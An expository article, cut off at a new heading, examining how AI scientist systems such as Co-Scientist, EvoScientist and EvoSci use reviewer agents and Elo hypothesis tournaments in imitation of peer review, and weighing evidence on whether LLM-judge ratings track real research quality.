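# Tournaments, debates and reviewer agents as peer review in multi-agent AI scientist systems

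## What peer review does for science, and what AI scientist systems copy from it

An AI scientist system is software that uses language models to carry out several stages of research, such as proposing ideas, running experiments and writing papers. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. Many AI scientist systems divide the work among agents, which are language models given a role, instructions and often tools such as a search engine or a place to run code. One agent proposes a hypothesis, others criticise it, and a tournament or an automated reviewer selects which hypotheses to keep. The designers borrowed this arrangement from human science, where researchers judge one another's work.

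In the narrow sense, peer review means that an editor sends a manuscript to a few expert referees, who report its faults and advise for or against publication. This is one step in a larger institution, which *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes as a means of getting reliable collective knowledge out of fallible individuals. Three functions of that institution matter for judging the AI scientist systems that copy it: credit, criticism and replication.

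### Credit, criticism and replication

Credit rewards researchers for being first and for being right. The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, observed that scientists do not own their findings in the ordinary sense. Anyone may use Boyle's law, for example, though it carries Boyle's name. The only property right a discoverer keeps is recognition, and researchers must publish their results to get it. The desire for recognition also leads to disputes over who came first, such as the one between Newton and Leibniz over the calculus. Philosophers have since modelled how rewarding priority spreads researchers across rival approaches. *The reward system of science* counts both symbolic and material rewards as recognition.

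Criticism means that other people look for faults, as referees before publication and as readers and rivals afterwards. Referees usually judge at the same time whether the evidence supports the claim and how much attention the claim deserves. Törnberg attributes this mixture partly to limited space in journals, which had to pick findings that were important as well as sound. As a result, repeat studies and negative results have often been hard to publish, however careful the work. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment (2026)* describes peer review as a way of rationing expert attention, and publication as a probabilistic signal that a result is true. That signal weakens once plausible papers take less effort to produce than to check, and an AI scientist system can write a manuscript in under a day.

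Replication means testing the same claim again with new data, whereas a referee criticizing a paper normally has only the manuscript and their own knowledge. That may be enough to spot a broken proof or an experiment without a proper control, but not to tell whether the effect would appear in a second sample. Scientific credit discourages replication because it goes to whoever reported the finding first.

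### Merton's four norms

Merton's essay asked which rules scientists hold to be binding on one another, given that nobody had written them down. It named four.

- **Universalism**: impersonal standards decide whether a claim stands, whoever makes it. No Nuremberg decree, Merton wrote, could invalidate the Haber process, a method of making ammonia whose inventor was of Jewish descent.
- **Communism**: findings belong to everyone, and secrecy is a breach. Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself, won admiration for his talent and disapproval for his silence. Scientists now tend to say "communality", as BITSS, in *Merton’s norms and the Scientific Ethos*, points out, because of the political sense of the older word.
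- **Disinterestedness**: researchers answer to their peers for their conduct, whatever their private motives. Merton's example was the rarity of fraud in science.
- **Organised scepticism**: scientists suspend judgement and test beliefs against evidence and logic, including beliefs that a church or a state treats as sacred.

Scientists accept these rules but do not always follow them. Merton himself described how scholars in the First World War dismissed enemy science on national grounds.

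The claim about fraud has not held up well, but Merton's explanation for it is the part of the essay most relevant to AI systems. He saw no good evidence that science recruits unusually honest people. He argued that scientists behave because expert colleagues can check their results and because getting caught has serious consequences. If he is right, a designer might not need honest agents, only agents under close enough scrutiny. But the penalties are harder to reproduce in software than the scrutiny. A human researcher has one career to lose, whereas, as Törnberg notes, an operator can copy an agent, replace it or run it under a new identity, which weakens any incentive that works through reputation.

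### Which parts the AI systems imitate

AI scientist systems vary in how much of the research they do. For inclusion in its survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) requires only that a language model carry out at least one stage of research and choose its own next action within that stage. The AI Scientist, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, covers the process from the idea to a finished paper and a review of that paper. The system in Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) stops at hypotheses and a research proposal, and a human scientist then decides whether to pursue them.

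The closest imitation of peer review is the reviewer agent, which criticises or scores another agent's hypothesis or paper as a referee would. Google DeepMind calls the one in its system a "virtual peer reviewer". A hypothesis tournament ranks hypotheses through pairwise comparisons and stands in for the competition for attention and funds. Grant panels and selective journals do the same sorting without pairwise matches, and in both cases the selected ideas are developed further.

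AI scientist systems copy the editor's role with a meta-review, a summary that combines several reviews. In The AI Scientist, a model acting as an area chair, the conference equivalent of a journal editor, reads five reviews and issues a decision. In Co-Scientist, the summary goes back to the other agents as advice, which is closer to an editor's letter asking for revisions.

Social scientists built replication markets to forecast which findings by human researchers would hold up. In these prediction markets, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, and the price serves as a forecast. The markets formalise experts' informal opinions about which results to trust.

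Replication is less common in these systems. The AI Scientist has a component with that name, but it reruns the system's own experiment with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. This measures how much the result varies by chance, but no one else checks the claim, and an error in the code will recur in every run.

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, a deployment of about ten thousand agents that copies peer review more completely. Lead agents compete for grants of computing time and build reputations. Three judge agents separately score each proposal on whether the method supports the claim, whether the work is worth the resources it would use, and whether the risk is worth taking. "Skeptic" agents can win grants to replicate or refute earlier results, and they never exchange messages with the agents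 whose work they check. In an early round, one group reported a small gain from a language-model training method. A second group rebuilt the whole procedure and found a gain more than twice as large, and other groups that tested the claim did not all agree. The disagreement remains unresolved, which is roughly what one would expect when replication is working in a young field.

Those groups disagreed over the results of training runs, which is different from a dispute between two reviewers. An external check is a test whose result does not depend on a language model's opinion, such as an experiment, a code run or a proof checker (a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof). An LLM judge is a language model whose verdict serves as the measure of quality. Ding and colleagues give examples of both. FunSearch, a system for mathematical problems, runs every program its language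 model proposes through an automatic evaluator and has produced real advances. ChemCrow's developers, who built a chemistry agent, found that the model GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when grading its own.

### How noisy human review is

Developers of automated reviewers usually compare them with human reviewers, so the standard is the quality of human review, which is not high. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading conference in machine learning, a field that publishes mainly at conferences rather than in journals. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the programme chairs sent 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the papers.

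*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021. The organisers picked 10% of submissions at random, made a second copy of each, and gave the two copies to different reviewers under different area chairs. The committees did not know that a paper had been duplicated, but its authors did, and were instructed to answer each set of reviews independently. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first scores came out, authors later withdrew 118. The decisions on the other 764 were as follows.

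| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **First committee accepted** | 99 | 107 |
| **First committee rejected** | 96 | 462 |

The committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers (23%), or 27% excluding withdrawn papers. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. About half of the papers that one committee accepted (50.6%) were rejected by the other. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) applies a statistical model to public reviews from ICLR, another large conference, and estimates 20 to 25% disagreement between 2017 and 2025. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the same model, assuming four reviewers per paper, estimated 21.9% for the 2021 experiment, while the organisers observed 26.6%.

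Lu and colleagues turn the 2021 table into error rates to compare human reviewers with software. They treat the first committee's decisions as correct and measure the second committee's against them. The first committee rejected 558 papers, and the second accepted 96 of those. The false positive rate, the share of bad papers accepted, is therefore 96/558, or 0.17. The false negative rate, the share of good papers rejected, is 107/206, or 0.52. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good papers accepted (0.48) and the share of bad papers rejected (0.83). Lu and colleagues give it as 0.66, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss.

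Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that match, would be misleading. The second committee matched the first on 73% of papers, but a reviewer who rejected everything would also have matched on 73%, because most papers are rejected. Balanced accuracy gives that reviewer 0.50.

These figures measure agreement, not whether either committee was right. If the two committees made independent mistakes, equally often on good papers and bad, then matching on 73% of papers would mean that each was right about 84% of the time. If both favored fashionable topics, they could agree more often than either was right. *APRES (2026)* repeated the exercise with language models in place of committees and found them more consistent than people. That doesn't show they were more accurate, since a reviewer that rejected every paper would also be perfectly consistent.

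Human review is also least reliable at picking the very best papers. NeurIPS selects a few papers for talks or special mention. One committee selected 29 of the duplicated papers and the other selected 25, but they agreed on three, only slightly better than chance. Hypothesis tournaments are meant to find the best few candidates, and a system that matched human reviewers at that task would not have achieved much.

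Some of the noise is harmless. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs and senior area chairs about the split decisions, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. Only 7% were that the other committee had been right. The most important splits are those where one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed (an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method, or earlier work that was too similar). Such a split is a sign that review is working, because one group knew or noticed something the other did not. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) therefore count disagreement among experts as a useful feature of peer review in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, and note that a second review nearly identical to the first adds little.

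Authors need help judging their own papers. In a survey at the same conference, the median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted about 26% of papers. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed with each other about a third of the time.

Each engineered mechanism should therefore be judged by whether it adds information that the idea's author lacked. A referee who knows of an earlier paper adds some, and so does an experiment that fails. Whether a reviewer agent does depends on what it has to work with. If it runs on the same model as the author and reads the same documents, it may still catch a slip, as a writer does when rereading a draft. But it is likely to share the author's blind spots, and agreement among ten such agents may be little better than the judgment of one.

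## How a hypothesis tournament works

Hypothesis tournaments usually take their scoring method from chess. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, a score that rises or falls each time a language model compares the hypothesis with another and picks the better one.

The best-documented tournament of this kind runs inside Google's Co-Scientist. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) announced the system in February 2025. Fifteen months later, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) explained how it works. In the version it describes, every agent runs on Gemini 2.0.

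In the running example, a scientist asks for a new hypothesis about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. The scientist wants to know whether ALS could result from phosphorylation (the attachment of phosphate groups to a protein) of the nuclear pore complex, the gateway through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus.

### From a research goal to a reviewed hypothesis

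Co-Scientist first turns the request into a research plan that lists the scientist's constraints and the criteria for a good answer. By default, a hypothesis should fit the goal and be plausible, novel, testable and safe. The scientist can add other criteria, such as limits on which experimental techniques the laboratory can use. The system later uses the same criteria to judge which hypothesis is better in each match.

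The Generation agent then writes the hypothesis. It may search the web for papers, summarise them and build on the summary. It may simulate a debate in which the model plays several experts, who argue for several turns and finish with a refined proposal. It may also look for intermediate assumptions that a laboratory could test and that, if true, would together amount to a discovery. Once a run is under way, the agent also reads the existing hypotheses and looks for areas that none of them covers.

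The Reflection agent, the system's reviewer, then examines the hypotheses. It has six ways of reviewing. In the initial review, it quickly discards hypotheses that are plainly flawed, already known or unsafe, without using outside tools. In the full review, it searches the literature before judging the remaining hypotheses on correctness, quality and novelty.

Search greatly improves the agent's judgments of novelty. Gottweis and colleagues gave the agent ideas that researchers had already published, which should score low. The agent gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. A model that cannot look anything up mistakes old ideas for new ones, and more careful reasoning would not fix that. Search helped much less with telling right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, it raised the reviewer's AUC from 0.643 to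 0.651. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5.

In a deep verification review, the agent splits the hypothesis into its assumptions, splits those again, and checks each one separately from the rest of the hypothesis. If one is false, the agent judges whether the hypothesis depends on it. A mistaken detail in the experimental protocol can be fixed in a later revision, but a false claim about how phosphorylation affects the pore might invalidate the hypothesis.

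In an observation review, the agent checks whether the hypothesis would explain existing experimental findings better than current accounts do. It adds any such findings to the hypothesis, but it often finds nothing important, and it found nothing for the ALS example. In a simulation review, the agent works through the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step and notes where it might fail. This relies on the model's ability to predict how real cells or molecules behave, which Gottweis and colleagues state as an assumption. In a recurrent or tournament review, which takes place after matches, the agent adapts its full reviews to problems that keep recurring.

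### Entering the tournament

The ALS hypothesis enters the tournament with a rating of 1,200, like every new hypothesis. The Ranking agent, which arranges the matches, cannot compare every pair, since 1,000 hypotheses make 499,500 pairs, so it favours matches between similar hypotheses and gives priority to hypotheses that are new or already near the top. New hypotheses therefore get a rank quickly, and most of the effort goes into ordering the top ones.

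The format of a match also depends on rank. The model compares top-ranked hypotheses through simulated debates of several turns, which focus on novelty, correctness and testability. It compares lower-ranked hypotheses in a single turn. Both formats end with a winner. The debates take more computing, and Gottweis and colleagues use them partly to reduce ordering bias, a language model's tendency to favour a candidate because of its place in the prompt.

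The Proximity agent builds a graph of how similar the hypotheses are, taking the research goal into account, and the Ranking agent uses it to find similar hypotheses. The graph also helps the system show the scientist a varied selection. According to Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*, the Proximity agent also removes duplicates in the commercial version. Gottweis and colleagues found that similarity correlated strongly with differences in quality, which suggests that neighbours in the graph are also fairly close in quality.

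Google DeepMind compares the tournament to AlphaGo and AlphaStar, its earlier systems for the board game Go and the video game StarCraft II, which improved by playing. The comparison helps explain improvement through competition, but the tournament differs greatly in how a winner is decided. The rules of Go determine who has won, whatever either player thinks of the game. When two hypotheses about ALS are compared, a language model picks the winner, and it can draw only on facts about ALS that it already has or has looked up.

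### Offspring, feedback and the budget

The Evolution agent uses hypotheses that do well as starting points. It might look up papers to fill gaps in the reasoning, make the proposed experiment more practical, or simplify the idea so that it is easier to test in a laboratory. It can also combine the best parts of several leading hypotheses, or deliberately move away from them to produce a different one.

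The Evolution agent enters each revision in the tournament as a new competitor and keeps the original in. Rewriting can make an idea worse, but a bad revision of the ALS hypothesis would lose its matches. This safeguard depends on the quality of the judge, since a revision that is better written but less well reasoned could overtake the original. In Gottweis and colleagues' tests, refinement raised average quality from 4.7 to 5.6 on the system's own automated score. On GPQA, where the answers are known, it raised precision from 70.9% to 75.4%.

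The Meta-review agent summarises patterns across all the reviews and match debates. The system appends this summary to the other agents' prompts in the next round, without retraining the model. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a search for existing drugs that might treat ALS. Such a drug has to get from the blood into the brain, and reviewers would notice when a candidate cannot in perhaps 90% of individual reviews. The meta-review adds an instruction so that reviewers always check for this in later rounds.

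On a dataset that Gottweis and colleagues built, this feedback raised the reviewer's AUC for spotting correct solutions from 0.521 to 0.597. On GPQA, the AUC rose from 0.629 to 0.634. The feedback seems to help, but the reviews still separate right from wrong only weakly, so the system has to rely heavily on its other parts. Because every agent receives the same meta-review, a mistaken objection that most reviewers raise could also spread to all of them. The Generation agent uses the feedback selectively for a related reason, to avoid tailoring its ideas too closely to the critics.

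The Supervisor agent oversees all of these and divides the computing budget. It tracks how many hypotheses await review, how the tournament is progressing, and whether new or revised ideas have been doing better. It then decides which agents to run more often and when to stop. According to Google DeepMind, most of the computing goes into verifying hypotheses.

Human scientists can refine the goal, write reviews, or enter their own hypotheses, which compete on the same terms as the machine's. At the end they receive a ranked list of hypotheses and an overview that proposes experiments and suggests experts to consult. For a study of leukaemia drugs, an expert clinician spent less than an hour writing the request, and experts spent about three hours choosing which candidates to test in the laboratory.

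Gottweis and Natarajan wrote that the system's self-improvement relies on the Elo ratings, while the later paper states that the Elo rating "is not the direct optimization target". Both descriptions can be right, because no training procedure raises the ratings, but they determine which hypotheses the Evolution agent develops and which the scientist reads first.

### The Elo calculation

Elo ratings work by comparing each result with a prediction. If hypothesis A has rating Ra and hypothesis B has rating Rb, the predicted chance that A wins is

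E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

With equal ratings, E is 0.5. A lead of 400 points makes A a ten-to-one favourite. After the match, A's new rating is

R' = R + K(S − E)

where R is A's old rating and S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. K is a constant that sets how far a single match can move a rating.

Suppose the ALS hypothesis, still on 1,200, beats one on 1,400, and assume K = 32. The ratings differ by 200 points and 10^(200/400) is about 3.16, so the ALS hypothesis's expected score, E, is 1/(1 + 3.16), or about 0.24. It gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), about 24 points, and moves to 1,224. The loser drops by the same amount to 1,376. If the higher-rated hypothesis had won, each rating would have changed by only about 8 points, because that result was more likely.

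A large K lets a strong new hypothesis climb within a few matches, but one odd verdict can also move its rating a long way. A small K keeps ratings steadier but needs more matches, each of which requires another call to the model.

### What a rating measures

In the example, the ALS hypothesis gains 24 points if it wins and loses 8 if it doesn't. If it in fact wins 24% of such matches, these changes cancel out on average and the gap stays near 200. If it wins more often, the gap shrinks. Ratings therefore drift until the predicted chance of winning equals the actual one. For two hypotheses that meet repeatedly, with A winning a share p of the matches, the gap settles around

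Ra − Rb = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

| Share of matches that A wins | Gap in A's favour |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 70% | 147 |
| 80% | 241 |
| 90% | 382 |

In a hypothesis tournament, the win probability p reflects how often the judge prefers one text to another, for whatever reason, whereas in chess it reflects how well two people play. Suppose one hypothesis about ALS is correct but clumsily written, and another is wrong but well written. The correct one will end up about 147 points ahead if the judge recognises it 70% of the time, but the wrong one will lead by the same margin if the judge is swayed by the writing 70% of the time. The ratings alone can't show which kind of judge produced them, and further matches would only measure the judge's preference more precisely. Telling the two kinds of judge apart requires evidence from outside the tournament, such as how the judge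 does on questions with known answers.

Repetition helps against random error. If a judge picks the correct hypothesis in 60% of matches and tosses a coin in the other 40%, the correct hypothesis wins 80% of the time and ends up 241 points ahead. The noise narrows the gap but doesn't change the order. Repetition doesn't correct a consistent bias toward confident language or fashionable mechanisms, because that bias pushes every match in the same direction.

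### Why compare in pairs

A system could instead ask the model to mark each hypothesis out of ten. This would take less computation, since it needs only one judgment per hypothesis, and EvoSci, a system discussed below, does use marks to guide its search. But marks are comparable only if the model applies the same standard each time. A model may give nearly everything a seven, or mark more generously when the prompt changes slightly. Absolute marks can also be far off, as with the novelty score of 6.14 for ideas already in print.

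To compare two texts, the model only has to judge which is better, without a fixed idea of what a score of seven means. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use Elo in *EvoScientist* because it can produce a stable ranking from noisy judgments without calibrated scores. Xiong, Ren and Xiong (2026) add in *EvoSci* that, in earlier studies, pairwise verdicts agreed better with human experts than absolute scores did.

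The drawback is that a tournament has no absolute standard. The winner of an Elo match gains as many points as the loser loses, provided K is the same for both. Since every hypothesis starts with 1,200 points, the pool's average stays at 1,200 regardless of quality. A hundred worthless ideas would spread out into high and low ratings just as a hundred brilliant ones would. Co-Scientist's reviews partly offset this by discarding hypotheses that fail when judged individually, before or alongside the ranking.

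A hypothesis's rating also depends on which opponents it faces. With K = 32, a hypothesis rated 1,400 that wins five matches in a row against weak newcomers, each rated 1,200, climbs to about 1,436, although its text is unchanged. The preference for matching similar hypotheses also makes ratings harder to compare across topics. If ideas about the nuclear pore never faced ideas about inflammation, each group would keep its own average of 1,200, so the best idea in a weak group could have the same rating as the best in a strong one. Co-Scientist only makes matches between similar hypotheses more likely and does not rule out others, but the fewer matches there are between groups, the less meaningful it is to compare their ratings.

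A judge's preferences can also be circular. Elo gives each hypothesis one number, which assumes that the hypotheses can be put in a single order, but a judge with several criteria may not have one. Suppose the judge prefers whichever hypothesis is ahead on two of three criteria, and three hypotheses rank as follows:

| | Novelty | Correctness | Testability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hypothesis A** | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
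| **Hypothesis B** | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| **Hypothesis C** | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Hypothesis A beats B on novelty and testability, B beats C on novelty and correctness, and C beats A on correctness and testability. If all three start at 1,200 and play those matches in that order with K = 32, they finish within two points of where they started. Their ratings then imply a nearly even chance in any rematch, although the judge would give the same verdict each time. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has limitations, citing work on this problem, but consider it a good proxy for relative ranking.

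A verdict also doesn't record the margin of victory, so a hypothesis that is slightly better than its rival gains as much as one that is far better. Some extensions of Elo account for the margin, and Gottweis and colleagues mention one as a possible later addition. But the judge would then have to estimate how much better the winner is, which would bring back part of the calibration problem.

### Two other tournaments

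EvoScientist, which Lyu and colleagues built mostly at the Chinese company Huawei, uses its tournament to choose one idea to test. A researcher agent drafts ideas, reviews them and branches off improved versions, up to 21 candidates in all. An Elo tournament then ranks them on novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity. Comparing every pair of 21 candidates once would take only 210 matches. The system expands the winner into a full research proposal, and an engineer agent writes and runs code to test it.

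The results also shape later projects. A third agent summarises the top three ideas as promising directions and stores the summary in a memory, from which the researcher agent retrieves the most relevant entries when a new request arrives. The third agent also records failed ideas. An idea counts as failed if the engineer agent finds no working code within its budget, or if the code runs but a language model judges the idea a failure after comparing the results with existing methods. The recorded failures are therefore based on experiments, though partly on a model's reading of them. But only the top idea goes on to an experiment. The second and third are stored as promising because the tournament ranked them highly, so a judge's bias could carry over into later projects.

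Lyu and colleagues tested the memory on 30 research requests, with Gemini-3-flash as the LLM judge. A version without either kind of idea memory lost to the full system on novelty in 80% of comparisons and on feasibility in 83%. A version missing only the promising directions lost on novelty in 67%. They also credit the tournament with some of the system's advantage in clarity over its rivals. That is plausible, but hard to establish from these tests, because no reduced version left out the tournament and the judge scored the final ideas on the same four criteria the tournament had used to select them.

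Human judges give the overall result some independent support. Three annotators with doctorates compared EvoScientist's ideas with those of AI Scientist-v2, another automated research system. On novelty, they preferred EvoScientist's ideas in 73% of comparisons and AI Scientist-v2's in 17%. On feasibility, the figures were 50% and 33%. The human and LLM judges agreed on the overall verdict in 90% of 120 pairs. Some of that agreement is to be expected, because EvoScientist won many of these contests easily and two judges who usually favour the same side will often agree.

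An idea that seems feasible on paper can also fail in code. When implementing the proposed method, the engineer agent produced programs that ran successfully in 20.3% of attempts, and learning from earlier projects raised the rate only to 21.6%. Some of these failures must be due to the agent's programming rather than the idea, but feasibility rankings made before anyone has tried to build the ideas are still forecasts.

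EvoSci keeps its tournament outside the research process. During research, a reviewer agent gives each idea absolute scores for novelty, feasibility, expected effectiveness and excitement, along with an overall score and suggestions. The scores determine which concepts stay in a knowledge graph, a network of theories, materials and phenomena from various disciplines. The system recombines groups of these concepts, introduces rare ones and drops those that led to poor ideas, then uses the resulting graph to start the next round of research problems. Xiong and colleagues found only a small benefit from this evolution. Average scores from automated reviewers rose from 3.38 to 3.42 on one conference's review form and from 4.33 to 4.36 on another's.

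The tournament comes afterwards and compares EvoSci's ideas with those of four other systems. Each system supplies ten ideas on each of ten topics. Every idea starts with one point, goes through five rounds and receives a point for each win. To force a choice, the prompt falsely tells the judge that a leading AI conference accepted one idea of the pair and rejected the other.

The procedure Xiong and colleagues describe is closer to a league table than to Elo, although they call the resulting measures Elo-based. A win over the weakest idea counts as much as a win over the strongest, so weak opponents can lift a mediocre idea. Five rounds allow only six possible totals, from one point to six, so many ideas must tie. This may be good enough for comparing systems, because luck in the pairings should roughly even out over a hundred ideas per system. It would be a poor way to pick the single best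 idea, which EvoScientist needs its tournament to do.

| | Co-Scientist | EvoScientist | EvoSci |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose of the tournament** | Guide the search and rank the results | Choose one idea to test | Compare finished ideas with those of other systems |
| **Scoring** | Elo, starting at 1,200 | Elo | One point to start, one more per win |
| **Field** | Grows during the run | Up to 21 ideas | Ten ideas per topic from each of five systems |
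| **What guides new ideas** | Ratings, reviews and match debates | Memory of top-ranked ideas and failed experiments | Scores from a reviewer agent |

EvoSci's results also show that a system's rank can depend on whether its ideas are scored or compared in matches. When all five systems ran on DeepSeek-v3, EvoSci came first by either method. The AI Scientist came second on average overall score under one of the review forms, with 4.68 against EvoSci's 4.90, but fell to fourth in the tournament, with an average of 2.83 points against EvoSci's 4.19. The ideas were the same, and language models did the judging both times. The AI Scientist's ideas had scored well above the others for feasibility but fairly low for excitement. It may have dropped in the tournament because the judge, asked to guess which paper a top conference had accepted, gave more weight to excitement.

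## Whether a higher tournament rating means a better hypothesis

When Google's researchers introduced Co-Scientist, they published four tests of its ratings and output, only two of which used a measure of quality from outside the tournament.

### Google's tests in 2025

In *Towards an AI co-scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) first tested the ratings on questions with known answers. They gave the system each question in GPQA diamond, an especially difficult subset of the GPQA science questions, as a research goal. The system produced competing answers and rated them as it would rate hypotheses. The researchers then grouped the answers into bands of 50 Elo points and calculated the share of correct answers in each band. Accuracy rose with the rating, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

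Most of the highly rated answers might have been to easy questions. To account for this, the researchers had Gemini 2.0, the model inside the system, answer each question 32 times, and used its success rate as a reference for each band. The 78.4% still depends on both the ranking and how often the system produced a correct answer to choose from.

This is good evidence that the judge's preferences can correlate with correctness. But experts already know the answers to GPQA questions, and a model trained on scientific literature may recognise them. Nobody yet knows whether a new hypothesis about ALS is right, so the judge has to go by plausibility, and wrong hypotheses can be plausible too.

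The second test followed the ratings over the course of a run. It divided the hypotheses for 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, into ten groups by when the system had produced them. Both the best rating and the average of the top ten rose from the earliest group to the latest. But the ratings came from the system's own judge, and the agents that wrote the later hypotheses had read summaries of earlier reviews and match debates. That feedback probably helped them write hypotheses that this judge would rate higher, even if another judge would see no improvement.

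For the third test, seven biomedical researchers supplied 15 difficult research goals and their best guess at a solution to each. These guesses were rated in a tournament against Co-Scientist's hypotheses and the output of five other models. As Co-Scientist used more computing time, its ratings rose above those of the other models and the experts, and they were still rising when the runs ended. When the system started from an expert's guess and refined it, the ratings eventually rose even higher. Co-Scientist's own judge scored this tournament too, and Gottweis and colleagues warn that the judge may favour qualities that have little to do with accuracy or with what scientists want.

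In the fourth test, the human experts who had set the research goals ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4 for 11 of the 15 goals. Co-Scientist had the best mean rank, 2.36, and scored 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Random rankings would give each system an average of 2.5, and with only 11 goals, chance would typically move that average by about 0.3 in either direction. The mean rank is therefore compatible with the experts having no preference. Gottweis and colleagues say that reliable conclusions would need larger studies.

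In ScienceArena, the evaluation platform of *OmniScientist* (2025), human experts compare anonymous research outputs in pairs, and the platform turns their votes into Elo ratings. This prevents a system from grading its own work, but the ratings are still based on opinions, and expert opinion can be a poor predictor of how an untested idea turns out.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

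The most direct evidence comes from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). In an earlier study, experts had scored research ideas in natural language processing, some written by human researchers and the rest by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts rated the agent's ideas as more novel.

For the follow-up, Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea to carry out within the researcher's preferred topics. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers could adjust details of the experiments, such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote short papers about the results. 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

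| Mean score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novelty** | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| **Excitement** | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| **Effectiveness** | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| **Overall** | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the projects were carried out, and lower on every measure afterwards. With so few projects, the final differences could be due to chance when each idea is counted as one data point. But the scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. Anyone choosing projects by the early scores would have picked mostly the model's ideas and gained nothing by it. Careless work on the model's ideas probably doesn't explain their larger drop, since reviewers gave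 the two groups almost identical scores for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea.

Within each group, scores before and after execution correlated only weakly in most cases. For the model's ideas, excitement scores before execution had a moderate negative correlation with those after. Noise must explain some of this weakness, because reviewers disagree at both stages and there were only 43 ideas. The later scores are also opinions, though the reviewers could see experimental results. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may write ideas that hold up better after execution. But the judge in a hypothesis tournament still sees what the early reviewers saw, a written proposal without results.

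### Predicting which AI method will work better

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and models predict which of two competing methods from AI conference papers will win on more benchmarks, the standard tests of a field. For each pair, a person or a model read descriptions of both methods without their results. At least one method in each of the 1,585 test pairs was published after the models' training data ended.

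On 45 difficult pairs in language processing, the majority vote of five researchers who knew the topic was right 48.9% of the time, about as good as a coin toss. The best researcher on each topic, whom Wen and colleagues picked after seeing the answers, was right 60.0% of the time. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for papers. It was right on 64.4% of the same pairs and on 77% of the full test set.

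Without that training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% and other leading models did little better. Wen and colleagues describe this as random guessing, but their scoring rule makes the models look somewhat worse than they were, because a model had to answer correctly with the two ideas in both orders. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so a score near 50% may reflect some skill, even if the model's answers were inconsistent.

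The closest test to a hypothesis tournament used unpublished ideas from the execution study. The trained system predicted whether each new idea would beat an existing method and was right on 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6%. That is encouraging, but making one random guess per pair would do at least as well about 8% of the time. The task also differs from a tournament's, which is to pick the better of two new ideas.

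Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, obtained similar results with a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which list how methods score on a benchmark, and applied the same two-order rule. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 20% to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. But the test methods came from the same years as the training methods, so the model was partly filling in results from a period it already knew. On 705 recent pairs from outside language processing, the best trained version scored 49.1%, against 46.0% for GPT-5. That version scored 67.5% on the test set of Wen and colleagues.

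In both studies, the skill came mainly from records of what had worked before, and written arguments contributed little. GPT-4.1 reached 48.0% accuracy when Wen and colleagues trained it on its own explanations for correct predictions, and 77.0% when they trained it on the outcomes alone. One of Mule and colleagues' most accurate models learned to give unsupported reasons, such as that an idea was "more recent" when neither description had a date. Co-Scientist's judge is a general model that debates hypotheses. It has had no special training on which hypotheses succeeded, so these results suggest that it lacks the most useful kind of information.

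### Predicting laboratory results

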